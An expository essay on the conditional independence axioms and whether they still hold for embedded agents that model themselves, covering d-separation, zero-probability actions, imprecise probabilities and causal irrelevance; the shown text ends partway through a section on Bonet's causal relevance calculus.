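# Conditional independence axioms for theories of embedded agents

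## What are the conditional independence axioms, and why does an agent inside its world put them in question?

Conditional independence is a relation among three sets of variables. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if someone who already knows Z would learn nothing more about X from learning Y. For example, a falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but someone who has measured the air pressure directly would learn nothing more about the storm from the barometer, so storm ⊥ barometer | pressure.

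Conditional independence obeys some general laws whatever the variables represent. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists treat a handful of these laws as axioms, which let them derive new independences from known ones without going back to the probabilities. Four of the axioms hold in every probability distribution, while two others, intersection and composition, hold in many but not all.

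An embedded agent is part of the world it models and acts on, with no fixed border between the two given in advance. A theory of such an agent needs a relation that specifies which parts of the world bear on which others, such as whether the sensor bears on the action or the action on the payoff. Conditional independence is the obvious candidate, and using it means accepting its axioms. But the axioms were developed for a reasoner who looks at a fixed list of variables from outside, and it is not obvious how many of them should still hold when the reasoner is on the list.

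### The relation and its six axioms

Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, give the standard definition. X ⊥ Y | Z holds in a distribution P when

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

for all values x, y and z with P(z) > 0. The condition P(z) > 0 looks like housekeeping, and usually it is. It starts to matter when an agent is certain what it will do.

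Conditional mutual information puts a number on the same idea. I(X;Y|Z) is the number of bits that Y gives about X to someone who knows Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ P(x, y, z) · log₂ [ P(x, y | z) / ( P(x | z) · P(y | z) ) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of values with positive probability. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X ⊥ Y | Z. If X and Y are two records of one fair coin toss, Y gives one bit of information about X, but none to someone who has seen the coin.

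In the axioms below, W stands for whatever the reasoner knows already. It may be empty.

- Symmetry: if X ⊥ Y | W, then Y ⊥ X | W. When Y is irrelevant to X, X is irrelevant to Y.
- Decomposition: if X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W, then X ⊥ Y | W. When Y and Z together are irrelevant to X, Y by itself is irrelevant too.
- Weak union: if X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W, then X ⊥ Y | Z,W. When Y and Z together are irrelevant to X, learning Z cannot make Y relevant.
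- Contraction: if X ⊥ Z | W and X ⊥ Y | Z,W, then X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W. When Z is irrelevant to X, and Y is irrelevant to anyone who has learned Z, the two together are irrelevant.
- Intersection: if X ⊥ Y | Z,W and X ⊥ Z | Y,W, then X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W. When Y is irrelevant to anyone who knows Z, and Z to anyone who knows Y, the two together are irrelevant.
- Composition: if X ⊥ Y | W and X ⊥ Z | W, then X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W. When Y alone is irrelevant and Z alone is irrelevant, the two together are irrelevant.

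A relation that obeys the first four is a semigraphoid. A semigraphoid that also obeys intersection is a graphoid, and either kind is compositional if it also obeys composition.

The first four need almost no proof once the relation is in bits. Symmetry holds because the formula for I(X;Y|W) does not change when X and Y trade places. The other three come from one identity, the chain rule:

I(X; Y,Z | W) = I(X; Z | W) + I(X; Y | Z,W)

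The number of bits Y and Z give together equals the number Z gives plus the number Y adds once Z is known. Neither of these two amounts can be negative, so the total is zero exactly when both are zero. If the total is zero, then both amounts are zero, which gives decomposition (for Z, and for Y by relabelling) and weak union. If both amounts are zero, then the total is zero, which gives contraction. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition Properties of Conditional Independence*, writes all three as a single equivalence.

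Boege's arrangement also shows how intersection and composition relate to contraction. If the pair (Y,Z) is irrelevant to X, four simpler statements are true: Y is irrelevant by itself, Z is irrelevant by itself, Y is irrelevant given Z, and Z is irrelevant given Y. Contraction recovers the irrelevance of the pair from two of these, one variable by itself and the other given the first. Composition starts from the two "by itself" statements and intersection from the two "given" statements, but neither inference is valid in general, and the chain rule does not justify either one. Intersection fails if Y and Z hold the same information about X, since each is then useless to someone who has the other, and composition fails if the information appears only when Y and Z are combined.

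The axioms have several sources in the literature. Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, used a few simple properties of the relation as a framework for much of statistical inference, and a year later developed them into a general calculus in *Conditional Independence for Statistical Operations* (1980). Sufficiency is a good example of the statistical ideas he had in mind. A summary T of some data is sufficient for an unknown quantity θ when the data are independent of θ given T, so one can discard the rest of the data. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn wanted to define causal independence in terms of probability. As a preliminary, Spohn (1980), in *Stochastic Independence, Causal Independence, and Shieldability*, proved much the same list of properties. He proved one of them, intersection, on the condition that the distribution is "strictly indeterministic", meaning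 that learning about some of the variables can never rule out an otherwise possible event among the others.

Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz chose the names in 1985, based on the connection with graphs. Pearl was interested in reasoning programs. A program with n yes-or-no variables and no knowledge of independences needs a table of 2ⁿ probabilities. Pearl and colleagues wrote that permission to ignore things allows a reasoning system to act on local information. Spohn conjectured that the list of axioms was complete, as did Pearl and Paz, but it is not.

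### Reading independences off a graph

Most people who use the axioms today encounter them through graphs. A directed acyclic graph has a node for each variable and arrows between nodes, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. An arrow usually stands for direct influence. d-separation is the rule for determining conditional independences from the graph's paths, which may run along the arrows or against them.

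In the chain rain → wet road → long braking distance, rain is evidence about braking distance, but not for a driver who already knows the state of the road. The rule therefore treats the path as blocked when its middle node is known. The same holds when the middle node is a common cause, such as the air pressure that affects both the barometer and the storm.

A collider, where two arrows meet, works the other way round, because learning the common effect can make two independent causes relevant to each other. An example is dead battery → car won't start ← empty tank. Suppose that each fault independently has a probability of 10%, and that either one stops the car from starting. Before anyone turns the key, the fuel gauge is no evidence about the battery. If the car then fails to start, the probability of a dead battery rises to 0.1/0.19, about 53%. If the driver then sees that the tank is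 empty, that probability drops back to 10%, because the empty tank already accounts for the failure.

In general, a path from X to Y is active given Z when every collider on it is in Z or has a descendant in Z, and every other node on it is outside Z. If no path is active, Z d-separates X from Y. The clause about descendants covers indirect evidence. If the car's failure is a cause of the driver being late for work, then hearing that the driver was late also makes the battery and the tank relevant to each other.

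Pearl showed that Z d-separates X from Y in a graph if and only if X ⊥ Y | Z holds in every distribution compatible with the graph. A particular compatible distribution may have further independences that the graph does not show. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses this theorem in a causal analysis of AI agents.

### The agent on the inside

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. For him the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and his problem is to find the input with the best output. Emmy has no such function because she lives in the environment she is trying to improve, and the action she takes is "just another fact about the environment".

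Much of the theory of rational agents describes agents like Alexei. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that no event in the environment could overwrite its policy. The same paper analyses a variant, joint AIXI, which is a step closer to Emmy because it treats its actions as the product of the same rules that produce its percepts.

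Demski and Garrabrant list four features of an embedded agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of parts like those around it. These features matter for the axioms because of how they affect the variables in the agent's model.

An agent's memory and actions depend on other parts of the world. The memory is useful because its content depends on what the sensor delivered, and the action depends on the memory. In the limiting case the dependence is functional, meaning that one variable fully determines another. Boege points out that a distribution with a functional dependence cannot give every combination of values a positive probability (unless the determined variable is a constant), and this positivity is the condition that usually guarantees the intersection axiom. Classical treatments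 often exclude functional dependence from the start. In *On the Properties of Conditional Independence*, a later survey, Spohn assumes that any possible state of some variables can occur together with any possible state of the others. A memory that correctly copies a sensor violates this assumption.

An agent smaller than its world also has to describe that world at several levels of detail, thinking mostly about tables and chairs but occasionally about what the tables consist of. In *Factored Space Models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) use the example of a gas, whose temperature is a deterministic function of the kinetic energies of its particles. This functional dependence arises because the temperature and the particles are the same gas under two descriptions, not because one thing copies another. Statements of the axioms usually take X, Y and Z to be disjoint sets of variables,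 and "temperature" and "energy of particle 1" count as disjoint because they are separate symbols, even though what they describe overlaps. Garrabrant and colleagues note that d-separation is not defined for a quantity computed from other variables unless that quantity has its own node, and that even then there is in general no graph whose d-separations match the independences exactly.

The agent also reasons about its own choices, which can violate the condition P(z) > 0. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and knows itself well enough to be certain which it will take. The other action then has probability zero, so computing its expected value by conditioning on it gives 0/0. A variable whose value is certain also gives no information about any other variable, so the choice of bill counts as independent of the money received, even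 though the choice determines that amount.

A little uncertainty about the action removes the division by zero, but the answer may still not be sensible. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's cases, an agent almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right is then strong evidence that the agent is malfunctioning, and it may keep going left for that reason alone. The conditional probabilities are all well defined, but they don't measure what the agent wanted to know.

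Finally, nobody gives the agent a list of variables. Every axiom is a claim about all the subsets of some list, and Spohn's definition of causal relevance, in the later survey, is also relative to a chosen set of variables. He grants that this may seem unwelcome but thinks it unavoidable. For an agent that starts from camera pixels, the variables worth having, such as the positions of objects, are functions of the pixels that it must find for itself. Even the variable "my action" is not settled in advance. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether the agent's choice includes what a second robot does if that robot runs the same program. An axiom that holds over one list can fail over a longer one that describes the same world, so a theory that requires the axiom also restricts which variables the agent may think up.

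### Three relations behind one notation

"X does not bear on Y" can mean at least three different relations. They are easy to confuse, partly because writers use similar symbols for all of them, and axioms that hold for one need not hold for another.

Statistical independence is conditional independence in one given probability distribution, and it can hold by coincidence. Spohn's 1980 paper borrows a hypothetical case in which yearly rainfall and the wheat harvest are uncorrelated. Among years of equal temperature, more rain goes with more wheat. But rainy years are also colder, cold is bad for wheat, and over all years the two effects cancel. If the cold did slightly less damage, rainfall and harvest would be correlated.

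Structural independence is independence that holds in every distribution a model allows, because the variables draw on separate sources of randomness. Two dice thrown in separate rooms are structurally independent because they stay independent however either die is loaded. *Bayes-Ball* (2013), which gives a fast procedure for finding the irrelevant nodes in a network, defines irrelevance this way and distinguishes it from independence in a single distribution. In a network, two sets of variables are irrelevant to each other whenever all their members are pairwise irrelevant, but in a single distribution, pairwise independence does not guarantee that the sets are independent. Garrabrant and colleagues extend structural independence to variables that are functions of one another, using factored spaces, which are sets of possible worlds written as a product of independent factors.

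Causal irrelevance is about interventions. Bonet (2013), in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance*, puts the question as whether changing X would alter Y, given that Z is fixed. The formal definition, which goes back to David Galles and Pearl, has no probabilities in it. Write Y(x, z, v; u) for the value Y takes when someone sets X to x, Z to z and some further variables V to v, with the background conditions u left as they are. X is causally irrelevant to Y given Z when

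Y(x, z, v; u) = Y(x′, z, v; u)

for every choice of V, all values x, x′, z and v, and every u. "Given Z" now means that somebody holds Z in place, which is different from finding out what Z is. Finding out that the car won't start makes the battery and the tank relevant to each other as evidence. Taking out the starter motor also guarantees that the car won't start, and it does nothing of the kind. The barometer is causally irrelevant to the storm, since nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down, although the two are far from statistically independent. Rain in the wheat example is the reverse case, uncorrelated with the harvest and still a cause of it.

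Requiring an axiom means something different for each kind of independence. For statistical independence, the first four axioms are theorems, so any agent whose beliefs form a probability distribution obeys them. Requiring intersection or composition as well rules out certain distributions, and hence certain states of belief, so one should check whether an agent in the world might have good reason to hold them. For structural independence, the requirement falls on the theorist, who can choose a class of models in which the axiom is true, though this may mean leaving out variables that the agent needs. Causal irrelevance leaves much less choice. Once the mechanisms are settled, it is a fact whether setting X would change Y, and an axiom that conflicts with such facts is false of the relation.

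### A sensor, a memory and an action

A small example shows most of the difficulties. Let W be a fair bit in the agent's surroundings, such as whether a door is open. (W here is a variable in the example, not the background knowledge in the axioms.) A sensor S matches W 90% of the time. A memory M copies S exactly, and the agent's action A equals M. The graph is the chain W → S → M → A.

Four bits have sixteen combinations of values, but only four of them can occur:

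| W | S | M | A | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |

The sensor's reading gives about 0.53 bits of information about the door. The memory and the action are exact copies of that reading, so they each give the same amount.

Statistical independence depends only on this table. Structural independence depends on where the randomness comes from, which here is two separate sources: the door, and an error bit N that is 1 with probability 10% and flips the sensor's reading when it is 1. The model allows any bias for the door and any error rate, as long as the two sources stay independent, and the table is one member of that family. Instead of using W and S, the agent could describe the same situation by W and N, the state of the door and whether the sensor's reading is wrong. S would then be computed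 from W and N.

Causal irrelevance depends on the mechanisms: N and W set S, S sets M, and M sets A. An intervention overwrites one mechanism and leaves the others running. If someone opens up the agent and writes a 1 into M, A becomes 1 whatever the sensor read, and the door stays as it was.

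## What breaks without decomposition, weak union and contraction?

An agent gets much of its information in pieces. The agent with the door sensor might read the sensor, check its memory a minute later, and later still notice which way it has started to move. It would be awkward if its conclusion that none of this is relevant to its question depended on the order of the pieces, or on whether they came one at a time or all together. Statistical independence never depends on either, and decomposition, weak union and contraction state this as axioms.

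### Evidence in pieces

For evidence that arrives in n pieces, the chain rule becomes

I(X; Y₁,…,Yₙ | W) = I(X; Y₁ | W) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁,W) + … + I(X; Yₙ | Y₁,…,Yₙ₋₁,W)

Each term is the number of bits a piece adds about X for someone who already has the earlier pieces. As with two pieces, the total is zero exactly when every term is zero. The three axioms together amount to the two-piece case, which Boege writes as one equivalence:

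X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W if and only if X ⊥ Z | W and X ⊥ Y | Z,W

Dawid had the three as one axiom to begin with, as Pearl and colleagues note.

The total does not depend on the order of the pieces, although the separate terms do. Take the car from the earlier example, where a dead battery and an empty tank each have a probability of 10% and either one stops the car. A driver who checks the tank first learns nothing about the battery from it, then gets 0.42 bits on average from trying to start the car. A driver who tries to start the car first gets 0.28 bits on average from that and another 0.14 from checking the tank. Both end up with 0.42 bits on average and the same beliefs about the battery. It follows that if every piece is irrelevant on arrival in one order, the same is true in every other order. An agent can therefore decide to ignore a batch of evidence without knowing the order in which the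 pieces will arrive.

Pearl and colleagues describe weak union and contraction as a guarantee that learning an irrelevant fact does not change any other relevance relation. Weak union ensures that irrelevant things stay irrelevant, and the fact that relevant things stay relevant follows from contraction and decomposition. Suppose that Z is irrelevant to X, and that Y is relevant to X but stops being relevant once the agent has learned Z. Contraction then makes Y and Z together irrelevant to X, and decomposition makes Y irrelevant by itself, which contradicts the assumption that Y is relevant.

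Without these axioms, an agent would have much more to check, and an agent much smaller than its world lacks the resources to check every subset of its variables against every possible state of knowledge. Without decomposition, it could establish that a camera image is irrelevant to its question and still have to examine each patch of the image separately. Without weak union, learning an irrelevant fact might make it wrong to ignore things it had already judged irrelevant. Without contraction, it could be right to ignore each fact in a series as it arrived, but wrong to ignore the series as a whole.

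### From a list of local facts to a graph

In practice, the axioms are mainly used to justify reading independences off a graph. Suppose an agent or its designer orders the variables and, for each one, names a set of earlier variables conditional on which it is independent of the other earlier ones. Drawing an arrow to each variable from every member of its set gives a directed acyclic graph, built from only one independence per variable. Verma and Pearl (2013) proved in *Causal Networks* that if a relation obeys the four semigraphoid axioms, then every independence that d-separation identifies in such a graph holds in the relation.

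The agent with the sensor makes a convenient test case. In the order door, sensor, memory, action, two entries on the list have any content:

- memory ⊥ door | sensor
- action ⊥ (door, sensor) | memory

The graph is the chain door → sensor → memory → action. The sensor blocks the only path between the door and the action, so d-separation gives door ⊥ action | sensor, which is not on the list. Deriving it takes all four axioms:

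1. Weak union, applied to the second entry, moves the sensor from the ignored variables to the given ones: action ⊥ door | sensor, memory.
2. Symmetry turns this round, and the first entry too: door ⊥ action | sensor, memory, and door ⊥ memory | sensor.
3. Contraction joins the two: door ⊥ (memory, action) | sensor.
4. Decomposition drops the memory: door ⊥ action | sensor.

Verma and Pearl's general proof has the same structure. It adds the variables one at a time and considers a d-separation that involves the newest one. The entry for that variable covers all earlier variables, so decomposition and weak union first reduce it to the variables in question. Contraction combines the result with an independence that the graph without the new variable already guarantees. Decomposition then removes any remaining parents of the new variable. If the new variable belongs in the conditioning set,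 a final use of weak union moves it there.

Each axiom therefore corresponds to a particular step in reading a graph. Without weak union, the reader can use a local fact only with exactly the background knowledge in its list entry. Without contraction, the reader cannot combine facts about neighbouring nodes into a fact about distant ones. Without decomposition, independence from a set of variables does not imply independence from each variable in it. Without symmetry, the list covers only later variables given earlier ones, and the reader can infer nothing in the other direction. The proof does not use intersection or composition.

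Conversely, a d-separation appears in the graph only if the four axioms can derive it from the list, so the graph shows exactly the independences that the list implies under the axioms. The order affects how much the graph shows, but not whether it is correct. Verma and Pearl also show that for any independence in a semigraphoid there is some order whose graph displays it, which is reassuring for an agent with no natural order to start from.

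Since the proof uses only the axioms, it also applies outside probability. Verma and Pearl's other main example is a kind of dependence between the columns of a database. For embedded agents, the important case is structural independence, which Garrabrant and colleagues prove to be a semigraphoid. An agent that can list structural independences in order may read a graph of them in the usual way without having settled on a single probability distribution.

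When some variables are functions of others, the independences found by d-separation still hold, but it can miss some. Suppose the agent's speech and movement each depend on its memory, with a little noise in each. Under d-separation, the path speech ← memory → movement is still active given the sensor reading. But the memory copies the sensor, so the reading determines the memory, and speech and movement are independent given the reading. Verma and Pearl describe an extension of d-separation that finds such independences by also treating a path as inactive when the given variables determine a node on it. Garrabrant and colleagues go further and give a version of the soundness and completeness theorem for d-separation that covers variables that are functions of one another.

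### Acts the agent is certain it will not take

If an agent with a deterministic program knows the program and its own inputs well enough, it ends up like the agent with the two bills. Every act but one has probability zero, even though the agent was deliberating to compare the acts.

The usual definition of conditional independence imposes no requirement on events with probability zero, so an independence claim is vacuously true of them. This convention ensures that the four axioms hold in every distribution. It becomes a problem when the agent has beliefs about such events, which it needs in order to think sensibly about acts it will not take.

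One way to represent these beliefs is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. A full conditional probability assigns a number P(A | B) for every possible event B, even if P(B) = 0. Cozman's *Independence for Sets of Full Conditional Probabilities, Sets of Lexicographic Probabilities* describes such beliefs with layers, which rank the possible outcomes. Rank 0 contains the outcomes with positive probability. Rank 1 contains those that get positive probability once the agent has excluded rank 0, and so on. To condition on an event, the agent uses the first rank that contains any of the event's outcomes.

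In Cozman's most extreme example, each of the four outcomes of two binary variables has a rank to itself. Applied to the agent with the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, the ranking could be:

- Rank 0: it takes the five and has $5.
- Rank 1: it takes the five and somehow has $10.
- Rank 2: it takes the ten and has $10.
- Rank 3: it takes the ten and somehow has $5.

This agent is certain that it will have $5. Conditional on taking the ten, it is certain that it will have $10. But all the unconditional probabilities are 0 or 1, so P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y) for every combination of values, and the act and the money count as independent. Structural independence and causal irrelevance don't have this problem. The act and the money are not structurally independent, because the model also allows distributions in which the agent sometimes takes the ten, and in those the money depends on the act. The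 act is also causally relevant to the money, because intervening on the act changes the money.

A natural remedy is to require more. X and Y are epistemically independent if learning any possible value of one, however improbable, leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. For full conditional probabilities this relation obeys symmetry, decomposition and contraction, but not weak union. Cozman's counterexample has three binary variables and leaves the numbers open. Here it is with numbers filled in, for an agent that can take either of two roads:

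| Rank | Road | Motor | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | sound | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | left | damaged | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | right | sound | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | right | damaged | 20% | 80% |

The agent is certain that it will go left and that its motor is sound. If it learned that the motor was damaged, it would still be certain of going left and would still give itself a 50% chance of being on time. It would also stay certain that the motor was sound, whatever it learned about the road and the arrival. The motor is therefore epistemically independent of the road and the arrival together, so by weak union it should be independent of the arrival given the road. But on the right-hand road, damage to the motor cuts the chance of being on time from 90% to 20%. An agent that used weak union to simplify its model would leave out the motor when considering whether to go right.

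Under stricter definitions of independence, a different axiom fails. The economist Peter Hammond proposed that the probabilities must also match after the agent learns more about either side, for instance that the road is the right-hand one. By this standard, the motor is no longer independent of the road and the arrival together, so the example no longer violates weak union. But the motor is still independent of the arrival, and of the road given the arrival. Contraction would then require the motor to be independent of the road and the arrival together, so contraction fails.

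"Full" independence, a proposed repair, adds the condition that the rank of a combination must equal the sum of the ranks of its parts. This is meant to stop unlikely combinations from carrying hidden information. In the table, however, damage has rank 1, the right-hand road has rank 2, and the two together have rank 3, so the condition holds, but contraction still fails.

Cozman discusses another definition, layer independence, which keeps the condition on ranks and applies the product rule separately within each rank. It satisfies all four axioms, and he believes it is the only known definition for full conditional probabilities that does. The result on this table is rather disappointing, because each rank contains only one state of the motor. The product rule therefore holds trivially, and the motor counts as independent of the arrival even on the right-hand road. The 90% and 20% are in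 different ranks, which layer independence does not compare.

The table suggests why it is hard to satisfy every requirement at once. Suppose the motor is independent of the arrival, and independent of the road given the arrival. Contraction and weak union then imply that the motor makes no difference on the right-hand road. Keeping both the axioms and the figures of 90% and 20% therefore means rejecting one of the two independence assumptions. The independence of motor and arrival is a promising one to reject, since it looks true only because the summary "50% either way" leaves out the lower ranks.

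Cozman tries this with lexicographic probabilities, in which an agent has a sequence of distributions and uses each one to break ties left by those before it. The later distributions then stay in the summary, and the example no longer violates contraction. But he finds another example that violates it, because a distribution that can never decide a preference still drops out of the summary.

The vacuous convention seems harmless for an agent that only predicts what it will observe, since the events left unchecked have probability zero. We can't assume the same for an agent that is choosing, because those events are its alternatives.

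### Beliefs that are ranges

Rankings also leave some questions without a definite answer. Suppose an agent is certain that its motor works and its sensor is accurate, and considers the two fully independent. It then learns that at least one has failed. Cozman shows that these assumptions do not determine which one it should suspect, since they are compatible with any probability between 0 and 1 that the motor failed. Wheeler and Cozman argue more generally that anyone who takes conditional probability as basic must accept that some probabilities are imprecise.

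A standard model of imprecise belief is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. Some theories of agents start from credal sets. For example, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses them to generalise reinforcement learning, with an agent that prepares for the worst case in the set.

Cozman and Walley (2005), in *Graphoid properties of epistemic irrelevance and independence*, examine what the axioms become for these beliefs. They call Y epistemically irrelevant to X given W when

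lowest E[f(X) | y, w] = lowest E[f(X) | w]

for every function f and all possible values y and w, where "lowest" means over all distributions in the set. If f(X) is a reward, its lowest expectation is the most the agent would pay for it, so the definition requires that learning Y never changes any such price. Epistemic independence is irrelevance in both directions. When all the probabilities are precise and positive, both relations reduce to ordinary independence.

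The main example uses a fair coin and two urns. One urn has two red balls and one blue, and the other has two blue and one red. Someone tosses the coin and then draws a ball from one of the urns, following a rule that assigns an urn to each result. The agent doesn't know the rule. It initially knows nothing about whether the rule assigns the same urn to heads and tails or different ones, but it might later get a clue.

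Suppose the agent wants to know whether the ball is red. At first the probability can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. If the agent sees the coin and then gets the clue, this range never changes, because either urn might still be the one in use. If it gets the clue first and learns that the urns are different, the probability becomes exactly ½ · 1/3 + ½ · 2/3 = 1/2. When it then sees the coin, the range widens back to 1/3 to 2/3 whichever side is up, which statisticians call dilation. The agent would at first pay up to 33 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the ball is red, then up to 50 cents after the clue, and only 33 again after seeing the coin. It could foresee that drop before looking at the coin.

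The coin and the clue together are thus irrelevant to the ball while the clue alone is relevant, which violates decomposition. Symmetry also fails, since the colour of the ball gives no evidence about whether the rule uses one urn or two. Contraction fails because the clue is irrelevant to the coin, and irrelevant to the ball given the coin, but relevant to the coin and ball together, since it is relevant to the ball. The coin is also irrelevant to the clue, and the ball is irrelevant to the clue given the coin, so epistemic independence violates contraction too.

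The agent's complete ignorance about the clue, which gives each answer a lowest probability of zero, accounts for only some of these failures. Cozman and Walley show this by changing the example so that a second fair coin decides between one urn and two. Every combination of results then has a positive probability throughout the set, and the initial range for red shrinks to 5/12 to 7/12. Decomposition now holds, but epistemic irrelevance still violates symmetry and contraction. Epistemic independence satisfies contraction in this version, but Cozman reports that in other cases it fails contraction even when all the lowest probabilities are positive.

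Without symmetry, "contraction" can mean two different inferences, and Cozman and Walley show that only one of them always holds for epistemic irrelevance. The agent can always combine evidence. If Z is irrelevant to X, and Y is irrelevant to X given Z, then Y and Z together are irrelevant to X. But the agent cannot always combine questions, which is the step from the coin and the ball separately to the pair. Cozman and Walley observe that Dawid and Pearl, in their verbal defenses of contraction, defended only the inference about evidence. The inference about questions becomes valid when the agent has precise probabilities for the second question given an answer to the first. In the urn example it lacks these, because it cannot learn from the toss which urn is in use.

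Intersection can fail for the same reason. Suppose that an agent knows that each of three coin tosses is fair but nothing about how they affect one another. The probability that the first lands heads is exactly 1/2. After the agent sees one of the other tosses, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, since the coins might always agree or always differ. Seeing the third toss as well doesn't change this range. Each of the two tosses is therefore irrelevant given the other, but the pair together is relevant. In ordinary probability, intersection holds when every combination of outcomes has positive probability. Here it can fail even then. Cozman and Walley limit how strongly the tosses can interact, so that all eight combinations have positive probability under every distribution in the set, and the range still widens from exactly 1/2 to between 1/3 and 2/3.

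Imprecision and zero probabilities are most damaging in combination. Cozman gives an example in which epistemic independence, and not just irrelevance, fails decomposition. The example could describe an agent with two hypotheses about whether a door will be open at noon, one giving a probability of 10% and the other 90%. The agent is certain that it will not press a button. If it did, a fair coin would decide whether to leave the door's state alone or reverse it. Given that the agent pressed the button and how the coin landed, the probability that the door will be open still ranges from 10% to 90%. Given only that the agent pressed the button, the probability is exactly 50% under both hypotheses. The door's state is therefore independent of the button and the coin together, but not of the button alone.

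These failures carry over to graphs, as Verma and Pearl's proof would suggest. Cozman's *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* shows that a graph built with epistemic independence and the standard condition on parents violates desirable separation properties. Adding a contraction condition restores d-separation.

Complete independence, a definition for credal sets, avoids these problems. It requires X and Y to be independent in every distribution in the set. Each distribution obeys the four axioms, so complete independence does too. But mixing distributions can destroy it. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* has an example with two binary variables. In one distribution each variable is 0 with probability 1/3, in the other each is 0 with probability 2/3, and the variables are independent in both. In an even mixture, both are 0 with probability 5/18, whereas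 independence would require 1/4. Adding the mixture to the set does not change any quantity's lowest expectation, so two agents could put the same price on every bet and still differ on whether the variables are independent.

Structural independence likewise requires independence under every distribution in a set, which the model fixes, so its axioms hold even when the agent is unsure which distribution is right. An agent that instead defines relevance by changes in its own ranges loses some of the axioms, and can therefore ignore less. Cozman and Walley do not consider this a defect of the definition, since the clue does change what the agent should pay for the ticket. They argue that in ordinary language irrelevance has a direction, and only independence has to be mutual. They add that epistemic irrelevance differs from causal irrelevance, which is also asymmetric but concerns what influences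 what.

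## Should causal influence be treated as symmetric?

Symmetry is hard to dispute for information. The memory of the agent with the door sensor gives exactly as many bits about the door as the door gives about the memory, and in general, if finding out X tells you nothing about Y, then finding out Y tells you nothing about X. Influence works differently. Opening the door changes the memory, but writing to the memory doesn't move the door, so we can't infer from "setting X does not change Y" that setting Y does not change X.

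Without symmetry, each of the other axioms splits in two. Decomposition, for example, could mean dropping some of the variables that might do the influencing (the source side) or some of those they might influence (the target side). Authors usually call the two versions left and right, but they disagree about which side the source is on.

### Setting a variable instead of observing it

Galles and Pearl compared the two kinds of irrelevance in *Axioms of Causal Relevance* (1997), and they defined causal irrelevance in a probabilistic and a deterministic version. In the probabilistic version, as Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) restate it in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, X is irrelevant to Y given Z when

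P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(x′), do(z))

for all values, where do(x) means that someone sets X to x. This looks natural, but Galles and Pearl found that in general it obeys only two trivial axioms. The trouble is that influences can cancel. Suppose a light comes on if the agent presses a button and a fair coin lands heads, or if the agent leaves the button alone and the coin lands tails. The light is on half the time either way, so the button counts as irrelevant. But if someone fixes the coin at heads, the button decides whether the light comes on.

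The button is irrelevant only if the coin is exactly fair. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, pressing the button gives a 60% chance of light and leaving it alone gives 40%. Galles and Pearl call an irrelevance stable if it holds in every distribution the model allows, which is the same idea as structural independence. If all of a model's irrelevances are stable, then X is irrelevant to Y given Z exactly when every directed path from X to Y passes through Z. Six axioms describe this relation completely. One is transitivity, which means that if X influences a single variable A, and A influences Y, then X influences Y.

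The deterministic version, with its functions Y(x, z, v; u), compares outcomes separately for each state of the background, so the coin cannot hide the influence of the button. Galles and Pearl concluded that this version obeys all the axioms of directed paths except transitivity. Here is a case where transitivity fails. A switch moves a dimmer between half power and full power, and a lamp counts as lit at any power above zero. The switch influences the dimmer and the dimmer influences the lamp, but the switch makes no difference to whether the lamp is lit. (Stability excludes this case, provided the model also allows other mechanisms along the same arrows.)

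Vashishtha and colleagues trained a small transformer on examples of transitivity in chains of three to six variables, and it learned to apply the rule to longer chains and to graphs with branches. They explicitly assume stability, without which the rule would give the wrong answer about the switch.

### The axioms of causal irrelevance

Bonet turned the deterministic relation into a logical calculus. In his models every variable has its own equation, which an intervention can replace with a constant, and after any such replacement the equations must have exactly one solution. He writes X ↛ Y | Z for "X is causally irrelevant to Y given Z". Five of his axioms come from earlier work by Pearl:

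- Strong union: if X ↛ Y | Z, then X ↛ Y | Z,W.
- Left decomposition: if (X,W) ↛ Y | Z, then X ↛ Y | Z.
- Weak right decomposition: if X ↛ (Y,W) | Z and X ↛ Y | Z,W, then X ↛ Y | Z.
- Left intersection: if X ↛ Y | Z,W and W ↛ Y | Z,X, then (X,W) ↛ Y | Z.
- Right intersection: if X ↛ Y | Z,W and X ↛ W | Z,Y, then X ↛ (Y,W) | Z.

The source is written on the left here. Strong union follows from the definition, which already covers every way of setting further variables. Strong union is false for evidence, as the battery and fuel tank example shows.

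Right decomposition holds only in a weak form. Suppose a lamp Y lights when a button X is down and the power W is on, so Y = X AND W. The power is off by default and the button does not affect it, so pressing the button changes neither the lamp nor the power, which gives X ↛ (Y,W). Ordinary right decomposition would then give X ↛ Y. But X ↛ Y requires that the button make no difference to the lamp however we set the remaining variables, which now include W. If we set W to 1, the lamp follows the button, so X ↛ Y is false.

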